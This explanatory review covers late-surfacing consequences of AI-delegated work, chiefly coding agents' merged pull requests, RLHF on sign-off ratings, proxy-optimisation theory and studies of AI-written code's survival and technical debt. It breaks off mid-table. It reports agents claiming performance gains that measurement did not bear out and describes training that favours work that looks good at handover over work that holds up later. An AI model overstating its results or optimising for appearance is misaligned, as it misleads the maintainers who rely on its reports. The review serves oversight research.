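# Consequences of delegated AI work that surface only after the principal has signed off

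## What can be judged at sign-off and what cannot

Delegated AI work is work that a person or organisation hands to an AI system and then accepts as finished, such as a change to a program, a report, a recommendation or an answer to a question. That person or organisation is the principal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the term for "the user, system designer, or company on whose behalf the agent acts". Sign-off is the moment the principal accepts the work, by merging the code, paying for the report, acting on the advice or rating the answer. A late consequence is a benefit or harm of the work that appears only after sign-off.

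Buyers faced the problem of hidden defects long before AI. In US government contracting, the *FAR Overhaul* defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of supplies or approves services, and it describes complex items as having qualities "not wholly visible in the end item". A defect is latent if it exists at acceptance but a reasonable inspection cannot discover it. Every other defect is patent. Under the standard clauses, acceptance is final except for latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud. A defect can be patent even if the buyer skipped the easy test that would have revealed it. The law firm Cohen Seglias cites a 1973 ruling in which a contract appeals board called a defect patent because the government could have found it "without undue effort".

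An AI system's task may also end before the harm to the principal does. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an assistant whose task stops when a dissatisfied user leaves. The assistant's reward excludes anything that happens after that point, although a disruptive answer may continue to harm the user.

### Three kinds of late discovery

Faults surface after sign-off for different reasons, and the reason determines what would have helped. Sometimes a check existed and nobody ran it. Sometimes no inspection could have worked because the outcome depended on later events. Some faults can be seen only by comparing many deliveries.

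Software provides good examples of checks that nobody ran. A coding agent, such as OpenAI Codex, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code, is an AI system that edits a software project, runs tests and submits changes by itself. It submits its change as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project (a parallel version of it) into another. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, can comment on the proposal, ask for changes, reject it, or sign off on it by merging it.

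*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software faster. In one, the agent Devin rewrote a slow function in the scheduling program Cal.com and reported that this cut its running time from about six seconds to about 70 milliseconds. Devin also added a test that would fail if the function took longer than two seconds. Three minutes later a maintainer suggested tightening the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin had opened it. Nobody reported re-running the measurement. The 85-fold speed-up may well have been real, but even a test with a one-second limit could not confirm it.

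Qi and colleagues then ran 30 merged fixes, which maintainers seldom visibly do. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, three improved less than the agent had claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. The sample is small and contains only fixes that came with a change to the tests, so 18 in 30 is not an estimate of the success rate for agent-written code in general. The results do show that the missing information was obtainable before the merge, although a trustworthy speed measurement takes repeated runs under controlled conditions.

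About half of agents' pull requests (50.2%) receive no review comments, compared with 37.9% of humans' pull requests, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Among agent pull requests that did get a review, 57.6% had only AI reviewers, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected merged agent pull requests and found that reviewers had given feedback or added their own corrections in only 15.4% of them. A maintainer can read a change carefully without leaving a comment, so these figures measure only visible checking and probably understate the real amount.

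At sign-off, reviewers cannot detect faults that depend on later events. Suppose a coding agent builds a feature on an outside library. The library works and every test passes, but two years later its volunteers stop maintaining it and the project has to remove it. A careful reviewer of the pull request could at most have estimated the odds of this. The legal notion of a latent defect does not fit, because there was no defect at acceptance.

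Technical debt is the extra future work that results from how someone wrote the code, and a reviewer can judge it only partly at sign-off. The reviewer can see that a function is tangled, but the amount of extra work it causes depends on how often someone has to change it, and a function that nobody changes again causes almost none. Similarly, a clean design helps only if the project grows in a direction that uses it. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of bad work, since a sensible choice can turn out badly through bad luck.

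Some faults appear only across many deliveries, as with passwords generated by AI. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security firm Irregular asked leading language models for passwords. A typical result from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, had 16 characters and mixed letters, digits and symbols. TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* reported that such passwords passed common online strength tests, some of which estimated that cracking them would take centuries. But a batch of 50 contained only 30 different passwords, and TechSpot attributed 18 of the 20 duplicates to one repeated string. An attacker who knows which passwords the model tends to repeat would try that string first.

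Unlike the problem with the abandoned library, this weakness was fully present at sign-off. Measurement could have tested the speed-up, but the user who asked for one password could not have found the weakness by checking that password, however carefully. Only someone with many outputs could see it, which in practice means the developer, a researcher or an attacker.

### How ratings become behaviour

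At sign-off, the principal decides whether to accept a piece of work, but that judgment can also be used to train models. A handover rating is a judgment of the work that someone gives at or near sign-off, such as a thumbs-up or a preference between two answers. Developers can turn these ratings into a reward signal, the score that a model is trained to raise.

The standard way to do so is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who trained systems to play Atari games and control robots from human comparisons. It describes three steps for applying the method to language models. Developers first collect demonstrations of good answers and train the model to imitate them. Next they ask raters which of two answers to the same request they prefer, and train a second model, the reward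 model, to predict those preferences. Finally they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores, with a penalty to keep it from changing too much. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model replaces human raters because their judgments are too expensive to collect for every answer.

The link between preferences and scores is a simple formula, given in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025). If the reward model assigns draft A the score r(A) and draft B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

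P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Suppose raters compare two drafts of the same work. Draft A looks worth 8 at handover but loses 5 later, for a total of 3. Draft B looks worth 7 and gains 1 later, for a total of 8. Raters who see only the handover tend to pick A, though their judgments vary a little, so A wins, say, 73% of the time. The reward model then learns a one-point lead for A, and training moves the language model towards A. If the same raters could judge the totals, B would lead by five points and win more than 99% of the time. Some developers try to get closer to judging the totals by using hindsight feedback, which people or models give after seeing the real or simulated outcome.

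How far training moves depends on the penalty. If the model starts out producing A and B equally often, the best it can do under the usual form of the penalty is to multiply each draft's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescale, where β is the strength of the penalty. The arithmetic comes out like this:

| | Before training | Moderate penalty (β = 1) | Weak penalty (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
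| Share of draft A | 50% | 73% | 98% |
| Average worth at handover | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Average total worth | 5.5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Every number the developer can see at handover improves while the work gets worse. Hiring more raters would not help, because they would only measure the one-point lead more precisely.

### When selecting on looks does harm

In the example, favouring the better-looking draft does harm because that draft also has the worse later effect. Suppose instead that visible and late quality are independent, and the model produces four drafts equally often, one for each combination of a worth at handover of 8 or 7 and a later effect of −5 or +1. Raters favour the two drafts worth 8 at handover, whose later effects average −2, the same as for all four. The average total rises from 5.5 to 6. Selection neglects late quality, since nothing steers the model towards the draft with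 a total of 9, but it does not make late quality worse.

Qualities that a rater doesn't check can still improve. Wang and Huang (2026) note in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that qualities often share a cause. Careful reasoning, for example, makes an answer both more coherent and more accurate, so a rater who rewards coherence also gets some accuracy without checking any facts.

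Problems arise when quality that is visible at sign-off competes for effort with quality that shows only later. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this problem in human employees. They consider a factory worker who must both produce output and look after a machine. Output is easy to count, but the machine's loss of value is not, so piece-rate pay gives the worker a reason to produce more and neglect the machine. When tasks draw on the same attention, a stronger incentive for one pulls effort away from the others, and the best contract can be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on any measured result. If the job can be split, the employer can avoid the problem by having someone else maintain the machine.

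Wang and Huang apply this model to AI training. They assume that a system divides limited effort among several qualities and that the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the uncovered qualities get no more effort than the principal would want, and strictly less in the ordinary case where every quality receives some. To illustrate the size of the effect with their model, suppose that one visible and one late quality matter equally, that each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that there are 100 units of effort. The principal would want a 50–50 split. If the system's behaviour is driven half by the evaluation and half by the principal's real aims, the split becomes 80–20 in favour of the visible quality. Late quality falls by 37%, but the combined value falls by only about 5%, because the visible gains offset most of the loss. Wang and Huang call such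 distortion inevitable, and their assumptions support this, but they do not show that it is always large.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. In their model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The system receives a proxy, a stand-in objective that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The proxy never changes, and the system keeps raising its proxy score, either to the maximum possible or without limit. They also assume that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, typically because each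 attribute has diminishing returns.

By the theorem, fully optimising the proxy then eventually lowers the principal's utility to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The trade-off condition is also necessary, since the guarantee fails for some proxies without it.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those that give the principal a utility of at least u. The proxy doesn't measure the omitted attribute, so the system can score higher by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one the proxy does measure. The starting state already had the highest score available at utility u or more, so the new state must fall below u. A system that optimises the proxy fully will score at least as high as this new state, so it will also end below u.

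Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that puts everything into revenue and engagement reaches about 7.1 on each and zero on the rest, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility first rises, then levels off and drops, so early results would have looked encouraging.

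How far the theorem applies to handover ratings depends on its assumptions. Late quality is a natural candidate for the omitted attribute. But RLHF does not optimise fully, because the penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and the theorem does not imply disaster where late quality cannot fall very far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the system can leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to keep attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them.

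Their other remedy is to let the principal revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most in the current state. Utility rises if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between revisions. However, this requires the principal to see the state the system has produced so far, so a developer who updates a model every month cannot correct for damage that takes a year to show.

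All of these results are based on the assumption that the rating fairly reflects what was visible at handover. When the output can also influence the rater's forecast of what will follow, ratings are inflated as well.

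## Open-source projects that adopted AI coding tools: early speed, later complexity

Technical debt should slow work across a whole project over months. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for this slowdown in 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Output jumped, then fell back within about two months, but the code stayed more complex by the study's main estimate.

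### Comparing adopters with similar projects

Teams can store a file of instructions for Cursor alongside their code, and the study used the date that file first appeared as the adoption date. Most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025, and the data run to August 2025, so the results describe tools well behind today's. Most projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

Projects that adopt a new tool may be growing faster anyway. He and colleagues therefore compared adopters with 1,380 matched projects. Each adopter's matches used the same programming language and, based on recent activity, were about equally likely to adopt. The researchers compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If adopters went from 100 to 150 new lines a month while the matched projects went from 100 to 120, the estimated effect of Cursor would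 be 30 extra lines a month rather than 50.

The comparison works only if both groups would have changed alike without Cursor. Their trends before adoption did not differ significantly, which makes the assumption plausible. The assumption could still be wrong if, for example, teams tended to set up Cursor just as they began a big push on new features. Many of the matched projects probably used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time rather than with work done without AI.

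The researchers measured code quality with SonarQube, a static-analysis tool. It examines code without running it and issues a warning wherever it finds a pattern associated with bugs, security holes or code that is hard to maintain. It also calculates a complexity score, which rises with features that make code harder to follow, such as nested loops and conditions. Warnings and complexity are surrogate measures. They serve as early signals of the extra work the code will cause, which takes too long to observe directly.

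### A burst of output

Projects made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes) in the first month after adoption than the model predicted they would have made without Cursor, and 14.5% more in the second. Lines added peaked at nearly four times the predicted number, a 281% increase. After two months, neither gain was statistically significant. A team that decided after four weeks whether to keep Cursor would have judged it when the gains were largest.

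Warnings and complexity stayed elevated throughout the six months the researchers charted. After adoption, warnings averaged 30% higher than expected and complexity 42% higher. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

The quality results depend on the statistical method, however. He and colleagues also ran two alternatives:

| Method | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
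| Main method: predict each adopter's path from all data without Cursor | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Older standard method (two-way fixed effects) | +83% | +18% | +26% |
| Separate estimate for each month's adopters, then averaged | +54% | −10% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

He and colleagues suggest that the third method had too few projects in each month's group to detect the effect, and note that it adjusts only for what projects looked like before adoption. Small groups cannot be the whole explanation, because the third method's 95% confidence intervals exclude the main estimates, reaching only to about +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, judging by the published standard errors. All three methods find the rise in output, but only two find the decline in quality, and He and colleagues advise caution about the decline.

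In the study, the effects on warnings and complexity were slightly weaker among projects that adopted Cursor after its agent features arrived, though those may have been different kinds of project. Popular accounts have been less careful. Bowley's *AI Is still making code worse* takes the study as confirmation of its title, arguing that the data show no reversal even though the tools improved a good deal during the period.

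### From debt back to slower work

If the extra complexity is technical debt, it should slow later work. He et al. tested this with a second model, which estimates whether more complexity or more warnings in one month lead to fewer new lines of code in the next. A busy month can itself make code more complex, so they used values from two and three months earlier to isolate the effect of complexity on output. They assumed that those older values affect later output only through the current state of the code.

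By the model's coefficients, doubling a project's complexity cuts the next month's new lines of code by about 39%, and doubling its warnings cuts them by about 33%. (The paper gives these reductions as 64.5% and 50.3%, but by its coefficients those are the gains from halving complexity or warnings.) The 42% rise in complexity would then mean about 22% fewer new lines.

That effect is real but far too small to explain why the burst faded. In the same model, Cursor nearly triples the number of lines added, and complexity would have to rise by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, to cancel that gain. Such increases are unlikely, according to He and colleagues, who suggest that many developers also grew frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Consistent with this, output remained higher in months when someone was still editing the Cursor instructions. But someone was also actively working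 on the project in those months, which would raise output with or without Cursor.

New lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. A team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few, and that month would appear slow in the model.

### Do the warnings matter?

Much of the increase in warnings seems to come from the increase in code. When the second model controlled for codebase size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity was only 9%. A reviewer who checks each change for warnings might therefore see nothing unusual while the project accumulates more code to maintain.

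The type of warning also matters, because the total counts a badly named variable the same as a security hole, though the first may never slow anyone down and the second can do great harm. In a sample from the adopting projects, new warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, and warnings about leftovers such as unused variables and commented-out code rose from about 7 to 23. Logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 and security warnings from 1.8 to 3.8, while warnings about outdated programming interfaces fell. These figures come from a simple before-and-after comparison without matched projects, and nobody recorded how long developers spent on naming problems or security holes.

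According to the newsletter Engineering Enablement, developers at more than 500 companies reported that code maintainability improved by 3.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while their confidence that their changes would not break things fell by 6.1%. The two measures had previously moved together. Code can apparently become easier to read without becoming safer to change, and a complexity score would not show the difference.

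The effect may also vary with project size. In *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, Niemeyer and Wessel (2026) used an interrupted time series to check whether trends in 1,091 open-source Python projects changed after generative AI spread. Code debt began to grow faster in small and medium projects. In large projects, code debt remained stable and architectural debt fell faster than before, but design debt rose. Code debt usually means local problems such as a convoluted function, design debt means a poor division of work among components, and architectural debt means a bad overall structure, such as tangled dependencies between major parts.

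The result for small projects fits He and colleagues' main estimate, since most of their adopters were small. The result for large projects is harder to explain. Large projects may review changes more strictly, or their developers may use AI for restructuring they had long put off. An interrupted time series cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its estimate of AI's effect may include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

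### What happened to individual faults

The Cursor study cannot show which lines the AI wrote, because an instruction file shows only that someone set the tool up. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) identifies AI use in individual commits. It covers about 303,000 commits that carry an explicit trace of an AI tool, such as a line naming it as co-author. The commits come from 6,299 GitHub projects and five tools: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. Some also contain human edits, and the dataset leaves out AI-written code that nobody labelled.

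For each commit, Liu and colleagues ran static-analysis tools on the code before and after the change. They counted an issue as introduced if it was new and on a line the commit changed. About 9% of commits introduced at least one issue, and together these commits introduced 484,366 issues, an average of more than 17 each. Of these issues, 89% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. A common example is an error handler so broad that it hides every failure.

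AI commits also removed existing problems. They fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

Liu and colleagues then looked for each introduced issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7% were still there. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin used a variable it had never defined, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed the bug after 42 days. Static analysis can find this error without running the program, so a check before the merge could have caught it. In another project, Devin wrote a web request with no time limit in December 2024, so the program may wait forever if the other server does not answer. That issue was still present when Liu and colleagues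 checked, though it may never cause trouble.

Older issues were about as likely to survive as newer ones. Of the issues introduced more than nine months earlier, 22.8% survived, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. If teams were steadily working through a backlog, fewer of the older issues should have survived. The pattern suggests that teams either remove an issue early or leave it alone, but the age groups come from different mixes of projects. Only following the same merged lines over time could confirm or rule out this explanation.

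The survival rate has other weaknesses. If a team deleted or rewrote a whole file, its issues counted as resolved even if nobody had noticed them. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, about 86% were genuine, and about 85% were correctly labeled as surviving or resolved. Even a genuine surviving issue may do little harm if later coding agents can fix it easily.

Most importantly, the study does not compare AI-written code with human-written code. Liu and colleagues left out this comparison because they could not reliably identify purely human work, since developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Earlier research found that code smells in human-written code also linger for a long time. The 22.7% therefore shows that faults persist after sign-off, but not that AI made this more common.

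### Churn and the 40% claim

Churn measures how much new code someone soon changes or deletes. The best-known figures come from GitClear, which sells code analytics to software teams and so benefits when managers worry about code quality. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), its first report on the subject, analysed 153 million changed lines from customers and open-source projects, and counted a line as churned if someone reverted or substantially revised it within two weeks of submission. The rate rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023.

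The increase coincided with the spread of Copilot, but GitClear's data did not show which lines were written by AI. Harding and Kloster report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, based on assumed adoption rates of zero in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Almost anything that grew over those three years would correlate about as well. Churn is also not always bad, since it includes the changes a developer makes when quickly improving a rough first version.

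The report also includes a projected rate of 7.1% for 2024, which the researchers obtained by having an OpenAI model extend the curve. Larridin, another company in the field, has since presented a rise to 7.1% in 2025 as a finding from GitClear's data, rather than as a projection for 2024.

By 2026 GitClear could measure AI use directly. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to compare developers over 2,172 working weeks. Regular AI users churned 9.4 times as many lines as non-users (87 a week against 9, rounded). They also produced 4.2 times as much, so their churn relative to output was a little over twice as high. Harding warns that heavy users were more often senior engineers or employees of start-ups, who work differently anyway. Regular users' output was only about 25% higher than their own a year earlier.

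GitClear's later 2026 report, written with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) quotes Harding as saying that churn had risen "only somewhat", but duplication was up 81% and changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year were down 74%. He and colleagues found no significant change in duplication, but the two studies use different thresholds. GitClear counts five or more repeated lines, while SonarQube usually requires at least ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens (units of code such as names and symbols).

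The same report found 47% more code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause. A program that hides its failures this way will look sound if the principal tests it only briefly before signing off, but it may go wrong much later.

The popular claim that developers rewrite 40% of AI-generated code within two weeks, a rate far above any of these figures, probably comes from a misplaced decimal point. *AI-Generated Code Is a Time Bomb* (Kunal, 2026) makes the claim in its headline and credits it to a study of 153 million lines, in which churn supposedly rose from 33% to 40%. GitClear's figures were 3.3% for 2020 and 4.0% for 2022. These figures cover all code in the sample, including code written by people.

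In the 2024 report, 71% of the lines that developers revised in 2023 were less than two weeks old. This figure, too, is easy to misread, because it is a share of revised lines, not of new lines. If a team writes 1,000 lines and revises 55 of them within two weeks, along with 22 older lines, then 71% of its revisions are to recent code but its churn rate is only 5.5%.

Alex Circei, chief executive of the analytics company Waydev, gives a more drastic estimate. According to AI Directory, he told TechCrunch that managers may see developers accept 80–90% of AI-generated code at first, but that revisions in the following weeks can leave only 10–30% of it in use. If that were typical, the 40% claim would be too low. But Circei's figure is a vendor's remark about what can happen, with no stated method or two-week limit, and it does not justify a claim based on GitClear's data.

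## AI-written code tracked for months after it was merged

Two-week churn rates such as GitClear's leave out changes made after the first two weeks. Liu and colleagues looked at older code but had no human-written code to compare it with. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) compared code by agents and people in 182 GitHub projects to which both had contributed steadily. They followed every line merged between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the study ended.

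A commit counted as an agent's if its author name, email address or signature identified a known coding agent. Some of the code counted as human probably involved AI help that nobody recorded, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Because projects replace lines for many reasons, Xia and Miller also classified the purpose of the commit that removed or replaced each line. They counted bug fixes, security fixes and reverts (commits that undo an earlier change) as corrective maintenance, but not new features, tidying, formatting or routine updates.

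### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Developers had almost a year to change a line merged in June 2025, but at most a month to change one merged in May 2026. Survival analysis accounts for this difference by counting each line only for as long as researchers could observe it.

Suppose a study follows 100 lines. On day 10 developers change 10 of them, so 90% survive. On day 30 observation ends for 40 recently merged lines, which leaves 50. On day 60 developers change 5 of those 50. The estimated survival at day 60 is 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. Dividing the 15 changed lines by the original 100 would suggest 85%, but that treats the 40 recent lines as if they had lasted the full 60 days. In general, the survival curve is

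S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each date up to t on which developers changed any lines. Here d is the number of lines they changed on that date, and n is the number of unchanged lines still under observation just before it.

A hazard ratio compares how quickly two groups lose lines. If developers change 1 in every 1,000 surviving human lines each day, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means they change 1.5 in every 1,000 surviving agent lines each day. After 180 days at those rates, 83.5% of the human lines and 76.3% of the agent lines would remain. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer.

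### Similar turnover, more repairs

For changes of any kind, Xia and Miller estimated a hazard ratio of 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45. The difference was not significant, but the interval is wide. At the rates in the example, it corresponds to between 77% and 86% of agent lines surviving after 180 days, compared with 83.5% of human lines. Results varied a great deal by project, with agent lines outlasting human lines in some and disappearing sooner in others.

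In the raw counts, 75.8% of agent lines survived to the end of the study, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but agent lines were younger on average, so developers had had less time to change them. The hazard ratio accounts for this difference in age and compares agent lines only with human lines in the same project.

The groups differed more clearly in why developers changed the code. Developers did corrective maintenance on agent lines at a rate about 46% higher than on human lines (interval for the ratio 1.02 to 2.08). Elsewhere, the same paper reports 49% (1.05 to 2.12), the figure later work cites. Both are correct because they come from two models of the same data that treat other kinds of change differently.

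Suppose a project merges 1,000 lines, new features soon replace 200 of them, and bug fixes then change 8 of the rest. The Cox regression behind the 49% figure compares the 8 with the 800 lines still in place, which gives 1%. The Fine–Gray regression behind the 46% figure compares them with all 1,000, which gives 0.8%. The Cox model therefore describes how fast surviving lines need repair, while the Fine–Gray model is closer to the share of all merged lines that a repair eventually changes. Both intervals are so wide that the difference between 46% and 49% has no practical importance.

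In absolute terms, the gap is small. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed about 4.0% of lines written by agents and 2.7% of lines written by humans, a difference of 13 lines per 1,000. Most of the gap appeared soon after the merge.

Xia and Miller also ran automated security scanners on the code before and after each commit. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as people did, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. In files that list a project's outside libraries, agents introduced 1.10 times as many known vulnerabilities per line. A scan before the merge could have caught many of them.

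The repair work may also grow as agent code accumulates. When the agent-written share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. That would raise a corrective share of 20% to about 21.3%. The increase was similar when Xia and Miller counted only commits by people. Their model allows for each project's usual rate and number of commits, but a project might enter a phase of heavy bug fixing just as its use of agents grows.

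Projects that merged more changes without review had a higher maintenance burden from agent code. The burden rose by about 6% for each 10-percentage-point rise in the unreviewed share, based on an estimate that it would be 1.75 times as high in a project that reviewed nothing as in one that reviewed everything (interval 1.01 to 3.04). "Burden" here means the hazard ratio for changes of any kind, including new features, so the result does not show that review prevents repairs. The six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller write that weak testing was also associated with a higher burden, but their published coefficient shows a higher burden in projects with a larger share of changes to tests, though not significantly.

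### Eighty-eight ways to analyse the same lines

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, first posted January 2026, revised November 2026) reports a more favourable result for agents. The revised version covers 2,794 pull requests from 215 projects, all merged by the end of July 2025, and tracks their code to the end of that year. Agent-written lines lasted longer than human-written lines in the same project, with a hazard ratio of 0.83.

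That result gives every pull request equal weight. If every line counts equally instead, the ratio is 0.91 and no longer significant. To show why the weighting matters, Rahman and colleagues imagine a project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each and are never touched. Developers have then changed 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests. Both figures are correct, but the 91% mostly reflects one large contribution.

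In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then tested how far such choices determine the outcome. They started from all 854,139 lines in their data, including third-party and generated files, and analysed them in 88 ways. The analyses differed in how they tracked lines, which files they kept, what they counted as a unit and as a change, and whether they compared code across all projects or only within each project.

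Some of these choices had large effects. A tracker that relies on line numbers can record a change to a line when someone only inserts code above it. In a manual check, about 36% of the changes reported by such a tracker were real, compared with 99% for one that follows the line itself. Xia and Miller update each line's position as the surrounding code moves, so their study should avoid most of this error. Keeping third-party and generated files also made human code look short-lived, because 96% of the lines in these files came from human pull requests and projects regenerate such files in bulk. With these files included, developers appeared to have changed 46.5% of human lines, compared with 25.0% without them.

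Rahman and colleagues analysed Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous engineer, separately from a "human-supervised" group of GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. For the supervised group, 24 of 44 analyses found that code lasted significantly longer than human code, 19 found no significant difference and one found that it disappeared sooner. When they randomly shuffled the labels on the pull requests, they rarely got so many results in the agents' favour.

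This result comes mainly from Copilot, though. When each line counts once, only Copilot's code differs significantly from human code in the same projects. The group is named for how companies offered the products, and nobody measured how closely people supervised each change, so the result is weak evidence that supervision makes code last.

Devin's result depends on how the analysis treats uncertainty. In comparisons across all projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code when each line counted as an independent observation. Only 3 did when the analysis clustered its errors by project, which allows for related outcomes among lines in the same project. Clustering is better here because a single commit that reformats 10,000 lines is one developer's decision, and counting it as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence makes the result look far too certain.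 For one Devin estimate, the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.91 without clustering and from 0.43 to 1.89 with it. Randomly shuffled labels often gave at least three "sooner" results, so the three found with clustering are not evidence of a real difference.

One pull request also complicates the comparison, because it contains 41.7% of all Devin's lines and developers changed only 4.8% of them. Across all projects, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 if each line counts equally, 1.19 if each pull request counts equally, and 1.56 if each block of consecutive lines counts equally. None of the 22 analyses that compared code within the same projects showed a significant difference. But only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, and Rahman and colleagues calculate that their main comparison would reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more.

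### What counts as a repair

Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and also found no significant overall difference between agent and human code, with a hazard ratio of 0.92. The results for corrective maintenance were not significant either, and their direction depended on how commits were classified. Agent code needed fewer repairs than human code when keyword rules did most of the classifying (0.68), but more when language models did (1.37).

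In one example, a commit message began with "fix:" and described updating the code style so that an automated check would pass. The commit changed 128 lines written by Devin, mostly by reformatting them. The keyword rules classified it as corrective, while two of the three language models classified it as an improvement to existing code. Xia and Miller's rules also use such prefixes, so some of their "bug fixes" may also be style changes.

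This is weaker evidence against Xia and Miller's finding than it may seem. The new study's keyword rules scored only 0.38 for agreement with human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the language models scored about 0.7. So the better classifiers gave the estimate closer to Xia and Miller's, and 1.37 lies well within their interval. The new data were too imprecise to confirm or refute the finding.

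Xia and Miller's classifier scored 0.94 when checked against one person's labels for 100 commits. In Rahman and colleagues' data, two people labelling the same commits had an agreement score of only 0.68. The two studies used different categories, so the scores are not directly comparable, but some of the 0.94 may reflect how that one person read commit messages.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a particular merged change. A candidate fix had to carry a "fix" label, edit one of the same files and be merged within 30 days. A language model then judged whether it repaired the earlier change, and manual checking supported 90% of the model's positive verdicts. Of agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a confirmed one, so about four in five changes with a candidate fix had no confirmed repair.

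During the period when the two groups could be compared, 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (interval 1.10 to 2.39). This supports Xia and Miller's finding without relying on line tracking.

However, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues may have exaggerated the gap by searching for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset. It holds about 5,000 merged human pull requests from hundreds of popular projects, so it must leave many out. Of the fixes they found to human code, people made 89%. If the missing pull requests contain more fixes to human code, the true rate for that code is higher than 2.34%.

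A reviewer would have had trouble predicting which agent changes would later need a fix, because they looked much like the others in review time, number of comments and number of commits. A difference appeared only among changes of similar size in the same project, where a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. A change that takes many commits before the merge may therefore deserve a closer look.

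### Differences between agents

Most of these comparisons pool products that behave differently. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) reports more churn over time in agents' contributions than in human ones, based on about 110,000 pull requests and five agents. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the results varied by agent and changed again when they compared code only within the same projects. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured how often projects reverted changes within 90 days. The table combines the two sets of results.

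| Author of the code | Lines unchanged after three weeks, all projects | Hazard ratio within the same projects (95% interval) | Pull requests flagged as reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
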